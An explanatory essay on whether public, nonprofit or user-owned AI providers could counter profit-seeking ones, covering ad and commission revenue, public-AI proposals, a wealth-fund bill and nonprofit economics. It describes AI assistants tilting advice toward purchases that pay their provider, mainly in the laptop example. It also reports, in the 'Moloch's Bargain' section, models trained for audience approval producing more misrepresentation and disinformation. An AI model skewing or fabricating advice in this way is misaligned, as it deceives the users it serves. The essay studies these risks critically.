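# Public, nonprofit and user-owned AI providers as rivals to profit-seeking ones

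## Why profit-seeking AI providers may fail users in the same way

An AI provider is an organisation that trains or runs an AI model and decides how the model behaves towards its users. The best-known providers are the companies OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and Anthropic (Claude). They compete with one another, and a user who dislikes one assistant can quickly switch to another. But switching protects users less if all the companies make money in similar ways, because their products may then share the same faults. This worry has led to proposals for AI providers run by governments, charities or the users themselves.

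### What a provider decides

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. The provider then makes many choices about how the model should answer. Its staff pick example answers for the model to imitate. They decide whose ratings define a good answer (hired raters, ordinary users pressing a thumbs-up button, another model) and train the model to get high ratings. They write instructions that precede every conversation, choose which shops and search tools to connect, and decide how much the model retains about each person. After release, they can compare versions on live users and keep whichever does better on measures such as return visits, upgrades or completed purchases.

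All these choices serve the provider's objective, which for a company is largely profit. A subscriber pays the same whether she asks one question a month or a thousand, so the company gains when she renews and when her answers are cheap to produce. Subscribers renew mostly because the model is useful, though flattery and habit may also keep them paying. Developers and businesses pay usage fees based on the amount of text a model processes, so the company earns more from long answers and extra steps. Advertising brings in more when users spend more time with the model and talk about things to buy. With commissions, the company earns money only when the user buys something.

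A woman whose five-year-old laptop has become slow could delete some files, pay a repair shop to add memory, get a used laptop from a neighbour or buy a new one. If her AI assistant's provider collects a fee from the retailer whenever the assistant completes a sale, only the new laptop earns the provider anything. The assistant could come to favour new laptops without anyone at the company ordering it to. An engineer comparing two versions may release the one that produces more sales per thousand conversations, without noticing that it mentions the memory upgrade less often. The company has a reason to hold back, since customers who feel cheated may leave. But this woman may never find out that the advice was skewed, because everything the assistant tells her may be true and she never sees the answer a differently trained assistant would have given.

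### What the main assistants earn from advertising and commissions

OpenAI began selling advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In early December, the company's finance chief said the rate had been $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, though EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that this peak may not last. OpenAI projects about $35 billion in total revenue for 2026. At $2 billion to $3 billion a year, advertising would be roughly 6% to 9% of that, though this compares a few weeks' pace with a full year's total. Subscriptions, business contracts and usage fees still bring in most of the revenue.

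Even so, the advertising business is growing fast. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. One reason is that inference, or running a trained model to answer requests, costs money with each use. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying ones, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), so roughly eleven in twelve pay nothing. A custom language model chooses the advertisements by identifying what the user wants from several turns of conversation and running an auction for the placement, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

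Google has done the same with AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October Google extended ads there to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions, promising to label them clearly. Two weeks later, after growth in Google's search business had slowed to 12%, *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) described a single answer for shoppers that contained four sponsored placements. Google also plans to bring ads to the Gemini app and to identify from users' conversations when they intend to buy, according to *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026).

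Commissions are at an earlier stage. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in October that the company plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) presents the fee as a new source of income beside advertising. Meta also plans subscriptions (Sunny K S, *Meta's Muse AI*), and Zuckerberg expects the agent to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). In November, OpenAI launched a payment service that lets its agents buy things for users, many of whom already ask ChatGPT what to buy (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*). OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now. Users currently review the items and the total before they approve each purchase, but OpenAI expects them in time to set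 spending limits and leave the buying to the agent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*).

These arrangements give companies a motive to tilt advice, but they do not prove that any assistant's advice has been tilted. A clearly labelled advertisement beside an honest answer is a much smaller problem than a tilted answer. The laptop case becomes real where a company uses sales figures to decide how to train the model or which version to choose.

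### Faults that switching cures and faults that it does not

Suppose one provider has a deal with a laptop maker and its assistant recommends that maker's machines too often, while a second provider has a deal with a different maker. These faults are independent, so a buyer who asks both assistants can notice that they disagree and look further. Comparing assistants can also reveal accidents of training, such as one model's weakness at arithmetic, as long as the other models don't share it.

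Now suppose that both providers collect a fee on any laptop from any maker, and neither collects anything if she adds memory to her old one. Their objectives are correlated, meaning that they depart from her interests in the same direction. If she switches providers, she will still be advised to buy a laptop, just from a different brand. Asking both may leave her worse informed, since she will probably take their agreement as a sign that the advice is sound.

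*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference precisely. Its market alignment condition holds when a non-negative weighted mix of the available providers' objectives approximates a user's interests, even if no single provider's objective does. "Non-negative" means that the mix can ignore a provider's objective but can't reverse it. In the paper's example, a doctor consults several medical models, each backed by a drug company. Every model gives good advice except that it favours its sponsor's drugs. Each drug has one manufacturer, so if all the manufacturers take part, these biases cancel in a simple average, leaving the doctor's own aim of treating her patients well.

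This cancellation requires the choice to be between one drug and another. If the best treatment for some patients is rest or exercise, every company gains from some prescription and none gains from the absence of one, so an average of their objectives still favours prescribing. The laptop case is similar. If all the available objectives favour a purchase, every mix of them does too, because removing the bias would require giving some objective a negative weight. The variety of providers' objectives therefore matters more than the number of providers. Where the biases can cancel, competition can, under some further assumptions, serve a user about as well as a perfectly aligned model would, as a later section explains.

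The main assistants do not fit either description exactly. Meta plans to charge for completed sales, which OpenAI currently does not do. Most of OpenAI's revenue comes from people and firms who pay for the service itself. The companies' objectives partly overlap, and the recent growth of advertising is increasing that overlap.

### An experiment on training for approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether pursuing customers can make a model deceptive when nobody asks it to deceive. Two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from political candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful to the source.

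For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions of a message. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different life stories, who each commented on both versions and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the version that the majority preferred. In a second method, "text feedback", they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new items per arena, and used GPT-4o to check every message for faults. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that training brought no improvement.

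| Arena | Model | Win rate against untrained self | Faulty messages, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | disinformation 5.7% → 7.2%; populist rhetoric 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | disinformation 5.1% → 6.4%; populist rhetoric 23.0% → 25.0% |
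| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | disinformation 1.7% → 4.8%; encouragement of unsafe behaviour 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | disinformation 7.8% → 5.5%; encouragement of unsafe behaviour 1.0% → 1.4% |

Most of the faults were small invented details that make a message more vivid. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description named no material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

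The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look worse than this. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training runs of Llama. In the run with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in Qwen's disinformation, from a run where Qwen gained 2.4 points. Only the social media figures, a 7.5-point gain and 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same run. The percentage rises in deception are also relative to low starting rates. Qwen's misrepresentation rose from about nine sales pitches in a thousand to thirteen, while its sales barely increased, which doesn't fit well with the idea that more deception comes with greater success.

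El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and education instead of life stories. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation again rose for both models under both training methods, though several of the rises in misrepresentation were no larger than the variation between repeated checks. On average, disinformation in elections did not change. Training two companies' models towards the same kind of approval therefore produced some of the same faults. Both became more populist and, less certainly, more prone to misrepresentation, but on social media with the first audience, one became less accurate and the other more accurate.

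The experiment is weak evidence about real firms. The simulated customers could not look anything up, return a product or remember who had misled them, and El and Zou point out that real users might punish fabrication. People preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain carried over to human buyers, but that trial did not measure whether the descriptions misled them. Companies also set limits that the simulation lacked. When the researchers tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election material through OpenAI's service, OpenAI's safety checks rejected the job, though the researchers found no comparable bar on training for sales or engagement. The trained models also spoke for sellers, candidates and influencers, while the woman with the laptop is consulting an assistant that is supposed to act for her.

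The experiment does support the mechanism in the laptop case, in which training on people's choices can add falsehoods that nobody requested. The training signal was approval, and no shareholder was involved. A charity that trained its model on the same signal would have good reason to expect the same drift.

### Owners and open weights

Changing who owns a provider is supposed to change what it trains for, and there are several alternative kinds of provider. A public body answers to a government and has a public mandate. It might run a public option, which is a public service that people can choose to use alongside private ones, or it might only supply public compute, which is publicly funded computing power for training or running models. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but cannot legally distribute it to the people who control it. A cooperative's members own and govern it, and here those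 members are mainly its users. A public benefit corporation has shareholders and seeks profit, much like an ordinary company, but its directors must weigh the shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose.

Openness is separate from ownership. An open-weight model lets anyone download, run and modify its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and methods. Qwen and Llama, the models in El and Zou's experiment, are open-weight models from profit-seeking companies, and a government could keep its own model's weights secret. Open weights let others become providers, so a university or a town library can run the model under its own instructions, with no shop's fee involved. But the downloaded model still contains whatever the original company trained into it, until somebody finds it and trains it out.

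The proposal is to add at least one provider whose owner wants something other than profit, creating a mixed market in which profit-seeking firms compete with public or nonprofit ones. The new provider would have faults of its own. A state laboratory might go easy on the ministry that funds it, and a cooperative might favour the members who vote. But if the new provider also refused the shop's fee, it would have no financial reason to keep quiet about the memory upgrade.

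## The case for publicly owned models and computing power

Governments already run libraries, broadcasters and postal services, often in competition with private companies. Supporters of "public AI" want governments to provide AI models too, or at least the computing power that models need. They generally want a public option alongside companies such as OpenAI and Google, not a replacement for them. They hope it would also help people who never use it, by putting pressure on those companies.

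### What supporters want to build

An AI service depends on a supply chain that runs from chips and data centres through data and models to apps. A government could step in at any point. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Sitaraman, a law professor, and Pascal, a former White House official, want the US government to build its own data centres, train models in them and hire engineers directly instead of paying contractors. They also want rules like those for railways and telephone companies. For example, a cloud company might have to serve every model developer on equal terms or stop developing its own models.

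The Public AI Network (2024), an advocacy group, also considers ordinary users. Its white paper, *Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good*, distinguishes projects that supply other developers with one input, such as data, from a full public utility that would run everything up to the chatbot. It cites the US Postal Service and the BBC as examples of what such a utility could become, though nobody had built one for AI when the paper was published.

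The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders compare AI to the postal service. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, on the blog Schneier on Security, they call for public models and computing power as a "counterbalance" to corporate AI. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) argues that most countries are too small to compete alone. It proposes that a group of countries set up a shared "Public AI Company", much as several European governments created Airbus to compete with American aircraft makers.

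| Proposal | What it would build | Who would govern it | Who would pay | Intended effect on private firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitaraman and Pascal | Public data centres, cloud services, datasets and models, with in-house staff | Federal agencies, answerable to Congress and the courts | The federal government | Contractors must offer better terms, because the government could do the work itself |
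| Public AI Network | Shared computing power, data and models; later, a complete public AI service | Public institutions or a regulator, perhaps with citizens' assemblies | States or donors to build it; usage fees or subsidies to run it | A minimum standard for price and quality, and cheaper entry for small firms |
| Schneier and Nathan Sanders | Widely available public models and computing power | Public bodies, with public input on ethical questions | The government | A standard that private services must beat |
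| Tan and colleagues | One leading AI lab shared by several countries, with national versions of its models | A consortium of national labs and companies | Governments, through advance purchases, shareholdings and public computing power | A large new competitor to ChatGPT and Claude |

The Airbus proposal describes its organisation in the most detail. Each country would contribute a national laboratory or a company, such as France's Mistral. Together they would pay for pre-training, the expensive first stage of building a model, and sell access through a single service. Each country's organisation would then adapt the model to local languages and run its own version in local data centres, much as national airlines fly planes from a shared manufacturer. Tan and colleagues would start with ten people, two labs, about $150,000 worth of computing time and existing open models. They also want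 a plan for closing the company if it fails to deliver.

Others would pool resources for research instead. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wants a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, with a budget of €35 billion over three years. Private firms could build on its results, but the think tank's governance plan, *Building CERN for AI*, leaves ultimate control with the member countries. Tan and colleagues doubt that a research consortium would produce something people use, because its members have little reason to focus on a product. But both sides agree that single countries lack the scale. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%.

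OpenAI might also have become a public project. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the company had asked the public sector for money before it took on investors, and that "there was no interest".

### A service to fall back on

The simplest argument for a public option is that people need an alternative if a private provider raises its prices, breaks down or refuses to serve them. Sitaraman and Pascal apply this to the government itself. They point to Elon Musk's control of the satellite network Starlink, which gave him a say over the course of the war in Ukraine. A government that depends on one or two AI companies would be similarly exposed, and a sole supplier could also charge it more. The Public AI Network has a similar worry about businesses. If thousands of them build on the same few models, the effects of an outage or a sudden price rise at one company would spread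 through the economy.

Protection against these failures requires more supply under separate control, but the supplier can still seek profit. Another profit-seeking company would do just as well as a public one during an outage, as long as it did not rely on the same data centre. For the same reason, a public service that borrows its computers from the big AI companies is a poor fallback. Sitaraman and Pascal raise this complaint about the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power but relies on those companies to contribute much of it.

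Skewed advice is a different problem. The woman with the slow laptop needs a public assistant whose provider refuses the shop's fee and so has a different objective. She also needs a reason to consult it, and she is less likely to have one when the private assistant's advice looks complete.

### A standard that companies must beat

A public option might also improve private services. Schneier and Nathan Sanders expect it to set an implicit standard that companies would have to surpass to keep customers. The Public AI Network calls this a "price and quality floor".

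If a public assistant of similar quality charged only what it cost to run, a company that charged more would have to lower its price or offer something extra. Any new competitor puts some pressure on prices, but a few large companies may prefer not to undercut one another, and a provider required to charge at cost has no reason to go along with them. Sitaraman and Pascal add that the government would not have to pay for shareholders' profits. They think the pressure would exist even if only officials could use the public models, because contractors would know that the government could stop buying from them. Government engineers could also tell whether a contractor's bid was fair.

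All this assumes that the public service is good enough to be a credible alternative. The obvious objections are that a government would build it too slowly and at too great a cost, and that private firms already offer the same thing. Sitaraman and Pascal respond that public money produced new technology in the Apollo programme and the early internet. Those precedents show that governments can pay for inventions, but they are weaker evidence that a government can keep a consumer product competitive from month to month, which a standard for chatbots would require.

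To set a standard for honest advice, a public provider must do more than charge less. It has to want its model to mention the memory upgrade, and enough users have to compare the answers and leave the company whose assistant left it out. Where the difference is hard to see, companies can ignore the standard without losing users. The Public AI Network suggests that public builders could develop safe and responsible practices, which a regulator would then require of every provider. Customers would not need to notice the difference, but the improvement would then come as much from regulation as from competition.

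In an essay for Aspen Digital, the public health student Diego Burga also argues that public services and regulation work well together. He compares health care in the United States with that in the Netherlands, where he says people pay less than half as much and live five years longer. But Dutch patients buy insurance mainly from private companies, under a national spending cap, so the example supports regulating private firms more than creating a public rival.

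### Infrastructure for other builders

Governments could provide the resources that chatbot builders need and leave the chatbots themselves to others. In *Leading Public-Interest Technologist Sees National Research Resource as a Potential Foundation* (Schneier on Security, 2023), Schneier describes a public platform on which researchers, small businesses and even the largest corporations could try out new ideas. The Public AI Network estimates that public computing power and good public datasets could save a new company millions of dollars. It also wants common technical standards so that customers can switch easily between models.

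Some of this support would go to work that the market neglects. Sitaraman and Pascal observe that technology companies have spent billions of dollars on choosing which videos and advertisements to show people, and far less on improving benefits for veterans. They say the same of AI safety research, which helps everyone but earns little for the firm that pays for it. Public laboratories could do this work without having to sell the result.

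Public infrastructure, though, mostly adds to the supply of computing power, which can train a charity's model or a retailer's. If ten new companies use it to build shopping assistants funded by commissions, users will have ten more assistants with the same fault. According to Euronews' *Public ownership of AI* (2026), the European Commission's proposals of June 2026 would triple Europe's data centre capacity within seven years and keep Amazon, Microsoft and Google out of the most sensitive government contracts. That would make Europe less dependent on American companies, but a European data centre can run an advertising-funded assistant as easily as an American one can.

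The effect on users depends heavily on who gets the computing power and on what terms. A government that reserved some of it for universities, nonprofits and cooperatives would help bring in new objectives. It could also choose a neglected purpose itself. Burga contrasts two projects that both count as public AI. New York's Empire AI provides computing power to researchers and small businesses without settling in advance what the resulting models are for, while Singapore's SEA-LION builds models specifically for Southeast Asian languages that the big companies serve poorly.

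Public developers also need computers to run their models after training ends. Without public computing power for this, they may have to release the weights for anyone to use. The Public AI Network warns that hosting companies can then profit from running the models while the developers still depend on grants.

### Public control over what a model values

Supporters' most ambitious claim is that a public provider would let citizens influence how a model behaves. Companies consider revenue when they make decisions that shape this behavior, such as whose ratings to use in training. Supporters want a public mandate to guide those decisions.

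The Public AI Network suggests that a public provider could, for example, refuse to pass information to advertisers, limit uses that help disinformation campaigns, or spend heavily on a minority language because its speakers asked for it. Schneier and Nathan Sanders add the choice of whether and how to train on copyrighted works. These changes depend on the provider having a different objective, so another company with the same aims as existing ones would not bring them about.

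Supporters disagree about how the public would exercise this control. Sitaraman and Pascal rely on the usual checks on government: Congress, the courts and the press. They acknowledge that the US government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected personal data in bulk, so they also ask for strict privacy rules and independent oversight. The Public AI Network wants the public involved from planning to maintenance and able to make developers change course. It mentions citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group discusses a question and recommends an answer. It also approves of the BBC's arrangement, in which a charter sets the broadcaster's purpose and the broadcaster pursues it independently.

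Public money alone does not secure any of this. Burga uses a definition of public AI from Joshua Tan, the lead author of *Airbus for AI*, which covers systems that are publicly accessible, publicly funded, publicly provisioned "or governed by a public body". Since a project needs to meet only one of these criteria, it can qualify even if a private contractor decides how the model answers. In *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, Cominassi and Bani similarly treat who pays for AI in Europe, who controls it and who decides its purpose as three separate political choices. They want French and Italian voters to have a say on them in the 2027 elections.

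*Airbus for AI* shows how these choices can conflict. Tan and colleagues want the company's leaders to follow customers' needs rather than political favour, because governments often steer contracts to their own national firms. They also want its long-term success to depend on competing with products like ChatGPT. That should protect it from interference by ministers, but it also gives managers a reason to copy whatever keeps ChatGPT's users coming back. El and Zou found in an experiment that training models to win approval can add falsehoods even with no shareholders involved. If the public company judged its models by the same ratings and return visits as its rivals, it might produce much the same models. Its mandate therefore has to cover how models are trained, including the measures engineers use to choose between two versions.

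### Public shares in private companies

In June 2026, American politicians took up another kind of public ownership. President Donald Trump said he would discuss government stakes with AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), though the White House had not said how large a share it wanted or what it would do with it, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had already proposed a "public wealth fund" that would invest in AI companies and distribute the proceeds to citizens (The Financial Express, *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*). Altman told Senator Bernie Sanders that he supported public shareholding but not the 50% that Sanders wanted, according to Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership ...*

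A fund that only collects dividends gives the public some of the profits without changing the companies' objectives. Under Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the fund's shares would also carry votes. The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, AI data centres, the chips and computers for them, or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue enough new shares to the government for it to own half the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so existing owners would keep their shares but their stake would halve.

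A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would appoint the members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. Members would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would cast all the fund's votes, publish them at least every three months and fill as many board seats as its shares allowed. Its representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even if it reduced profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

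These powers could change what a company trains for. Public directors might oppose a plan to collect commissions from retailers, for instance, and half the votes would block a proposal that needed majority shareholder approval. The bill would also force companies to separate their AI business from everything else within 90 days, which could mean splitting Google's Gemini from its search engine. But boards rarely decide which version of a model to release, and the commission's five goals do not include honest advice to users.

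The fund would also give the public a reason to want the companies to make money. Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund's value each year, or about $350 billion, would provide more than $1,000 per person. The fund could not sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, though he accepts that many AI firms are not yet profitable. Part of any payments could come from the advertising and commissions that might skew an assistant's advice. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute sees a further conflict because the government would own companies that it also regulates, taxes and buys from.

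The bill would create no new providers and would give a single owner half of each large one. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, which opposes the bill, warns that public directors with the same goals would vote the same way on every company's board. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors' conduct, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when the directors already agree.

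A public shareholder common to all the companies could help or harm users. If it opposed sales commissions, it could weaken the pull towards a new laptop in every assistant at once, which a single public provider could not do directly. But its mistakes would also reach every assistant, and users could not avoid them by switching. Suppose each company's objective is *U* + *cB*, where *U* is the user's interest, *B* is the pull towards a purchase and *c* is a positive number that measures the strength of that pull. Any mix of these objectives with non-negative weights still contains some *B*. The shareholder could make *c* smaller everywhere, but the bias would remain until some company's *c* reached zero. A public provider that refused commissions could start with *c* at zero, provided that it had no other reason to favour the sale.

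The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and Roll Call thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The same month, the journalist Ezra Klein proposed a public option in the original sense, a model developed by the government. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026), which opposes the idea, describes it as a government service that would compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Klein's proposal would not change who owns the companies, but it would give their customers another assistant to use.

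## The case for nonprofit and user-owned providers

An AI assistant could also belong to a charity or to the people who use it. Then no outside shareholders would profit from skewed advice, and the government wouldn't have to run the service. Economists and legal scholars developed the case for such owners long before chatbots existed. They studied hospitals, nursing homes and farmers' cooperatives to learn when an ordinary company is likely to cheat its customers and who might serve them better.

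### When buyers cannot judge what they get

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann made the best-known argument for nonprofits in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Buyers usually protect themselves by comparing products, agreeing on terms and complaining if the seller breaks them. Hansmann called it "contract failure" when these protections do not work. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) gives the example of patients who need a hospital in an emergency and cannot shop around. A company in such a market can lower quality without losing customers, and its owners keep the savings. The people who control a nonprofit cannot pocket the savings, so they have less reason to cheat. Buyers who cannot judge quality can still check whether a provider is a nonprofit.

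The woman with the slow laptop is in a similar position. She can tell whether her assistant is quick and polite, but not whether it left out the memory upgrade. If a nonprofit ran the assistant, a retailer's fee would go into its budget rather than to shareholders. That weakens the motive to skew the advice, but managers might still want the money for higher salaries or a larger model. The law restricts what a nonprofit does with its surplus, not how it earns the money, so the founders would have to ban such fees in the charter to rule them out.

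Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, objected that contract failure is a problem for donors, not customers. A donor to famine relief never sees whether the food arrives, while a customer at least receives the service. The user of an AI assistant is in between, because she receives an answer but never learns what is missing from it.

Nonprofits also succeed where buyers can judge quality well. Hwang and Lund point out that foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the furniture company IKEA. In Denmark, about 1,400 foundations that own businesses account for 5% to 10% of economic activity. Contract failure does not explain Carlsberg's sales, so nonprofit control must have other advantages, or at least do little harm.

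### Why a founder would give up the profits

In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) asked why even a selfish founder might choose to run a nonprofit. In their model, the founder first chooses the legal form, then collects the customer's payment, and only then decides how good the product will be, which no court can verify. Cutting quality saves money but also hurts the founder in other ways, such as by damaging her reputation or troubling her conscience. A for-profit founder takes the savings as cash, while a nonprofit founder can only spend them on benefits at work, such as a better office or shorter hours, which she values less.

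Suppose a retailer offers a founder $10 per user to tilt her company's advice, and she values the damage to her reputation and conscience at $9. If the company is for-profit, she takes the fee and comes out $1 ahead. If it is a nonprofit, she can only take the fee as benefits at work. If she values a dollar of those benefits at 80 cents, the fee is worth $8 to her, so she refuses. More generally, if she values the damage at *b* and a dollar of benefits at *d*, she accepts any fee above *b* at a for-profit and any fee above *b*/*d* at a nonprofit. Here those thresholds are $9 and $11.25, so a retailer offering $12 could buy tilted advice from either. Nonprofit status makes tilted advice more expensive to buy, and the increase is larger when benefits are a poorer substitute for cash.

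The founder gains from this restraint only if customers will pay for it. Suppose the assistant costs $10 per user to run and people would pay $20 for one they expect to be tilted. For each user, the for-profit founder earns $10 from the user and $10 from the retailer, and loses the equivalent of $9 in reputation and conscience, which leaves her with $11. The nonprofit founder needs a surplus of $13.75 to be equally well off, because each dollar of surplus is worth only 80 cents to her. She must charge at least $23.75, or $3.75 more than her rival. If people would pay $100 for the tilted assistant, she would have to charge at least $123.75, or $23.75 more than her rival. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that very profitable firms are unlikely to be nonprofits.

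This is discouraging for nonprofit AI providers. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, so a nonprofit could not recover much from them by charging more for honest advice. The model also assumes that customers correctly predict the quality each kind of firm will provide. But the laptop buyer may believe that her free assistant is already honest, and so have no reason to pay for a better one. A nonprofit would need subscribers who worry about skewed advice, or donors who pay on behalf of people who don't. In the model, donations also give a nonprofit less reason to cut quality, because it gains less from an extra dollar when it already has plenty of money.

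The founder must also be unable to collect the higher price and then turn the nonprofit into an ordinary company. In 2001, Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law made the promise not to do this "pretty credible", though they knew of some abuses. OpenAI has since converted its business into a for-profit company, which makes it more pressing to ask whether such promises are credible.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It calls it a mistake to compare what a nonprofit manager gains from cheating with what a for-profit manager gains, which is the comparison at the centre of this argument. The example above shows why the comparison can mislead. The nonprofit founder refuses the fee because $8 is less than the $9 that cheating would cost her, not because $8 is less than $10. If she had only $7 to lose, perhaps because nobody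 was likely to dismiss her over a scandal, she would take the fee too. Hwang and Lund also cite a 2008 study by Anup Malani and Guy David, who examined whether nonprofits mention their status in advertisements and concluded that the evidence did not support the idea that nonprofit status signals quality.

Glaeser and Shleifer note that reputation, competition and certification can also reassure buyers. They give the example of diamonds, which ordinary companies sell but a nonprofit institute grades. A nonprofit could likewise test commercial assistants for skewed advice without running one. It would need far less computing power than a rival to ChatGPT, but it would have to detect omissions that users miss.

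### What a mission adds

A ban on distributing profit leaves open what a nonprofit should do instead. Eggleston (2024), in *Nonprofits and the Scope of Government*, considers a government that pays an outside organisation to provide a service such as health care. The contract cannot cover every situation, so the supplier can cut quality or refuse to adapt the service in a crisis without breaching it. Eggleston argues that a nonprofit can be the best supplier if its mission is a credible sign that it will follow the spirit of the contract as well as the letter.

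In her model, a for-profit supplier cares only about its margin, the money left after costs. A nonprofit's objective is

margin + α*S* + (1 − α)*Z*

where *S* is the benefit to the public, *Z* is some other aim that the government does not share, such as spreading a religion, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the nonprofit's mission matches the government's. Imagine a cost cut that takes $4 of effort, saves $10 and does $8 of damage to quality. It leaves society $2 worse off, but a for-profit supplier gains $6 and goes ahead. A nonprofit with an α of 0.8 counts $6.40 of the damage as its own loss and decides against it. With an α of 0.5, it counts only $4 and makes the cut. If both α and *Z* are close to zero, the organisation is what Eggleston calls "for-profit in disguise".

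A city might hire a provider to run an assistant that advises residents on welfare benefits. The contract could specify languages, response times and scores on test questions, but not every occasion when the assistant should mention a cheaper option. A provider with a high α would train the assistant to mention cheaper options even when the contract didn't require it. In Eggleston's model, however, the government is assumed to know what the nonprofit wants. A city's purchasing staff can look at a provider's record and interview its managers, but someone choosing an app sees little more than the word "nonprofit".

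The unwanted aim *Z* also matters less to users who can choose. A government with a single supplier has to accept whatever comes with the service. A religious charity that ran one assistant among several might tilt its advice about marriage, but it would have no obvious reason to push new laptops. Users could detect the charity's bias by asking a provider that did not share it.

A mission may also influence how staff behave. Without shareholders to supervise them, managers could become lazy or self-serving. Hwang and Lund argue that a clear purpose can partly replace this supervision, because it gives managers a direction, motivates employees and gives outsiders a standard to hold them to. They include Anthropic among their examples because a trust with a public purpose has a role in controlling the company. Glaeser is less optimistic in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms* (2002), arguing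 that weak supervision often lets employees take over until the nonprofit resembles a workers' cooperative. He found signs of this in hospitals, museums, universities and the church, although all of them still did their basic jobs reasonably well, probably because they had to compete. Researchers at a nonprofit AI laboratory might similarly prefer publishing papers to improving everyday advice.

### When users should own the provider

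Users could supervise a provider themselves if they owned it. *The Ownership of Enterprise* (Hansmann, 1996) explains when this makes sense. Every firm deals with investors, workers, suppliers and customers. One of these groups may own the firm, while the others deal with it through contracts and prices. Contracts cost a group most when the firm has little competition, when leaving is difficult or when the firm knows much more than the group does, so such a group has the most to gain from ownership. But owners also have costs, since they must supervise managers, bear the risk of losses and reach decisions together. In Hansmann's theory, the best arrangement is the one with the lowest total cost for everyone involved.

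As an invented example, suppose an assistant has a million users. Under investor ownership, users lose $30 million a year to skewed advice and high prices, and investors spend $5 million on supervising managers, for a total of $35 million. Under user ownership, the firm pays an extra $12 million to borrow from outsiders, and members spend $10 million on supervision and joint decisions. The total is $22 million, so the users should own the firm. If disagreements raise the members' own costs from $10 million to $25 million, the total becomes $37 million and investor ownership is cheaper.

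AI users have good reasons to want to own their provider, because they often cannot check the advice it gives and an assistant that remembers years of conversations is hard to leave. But they also disagree sharply about what they want. A novelist may want a model that writes violent scenes, while a parent wants one that refuses. Members also differ over politics, privacy, and whether to spend money on improving the model's programming or its command of a minority language. A majority vote would settle these questions, but the losers would get a model they disliked and still have to help pay for it.

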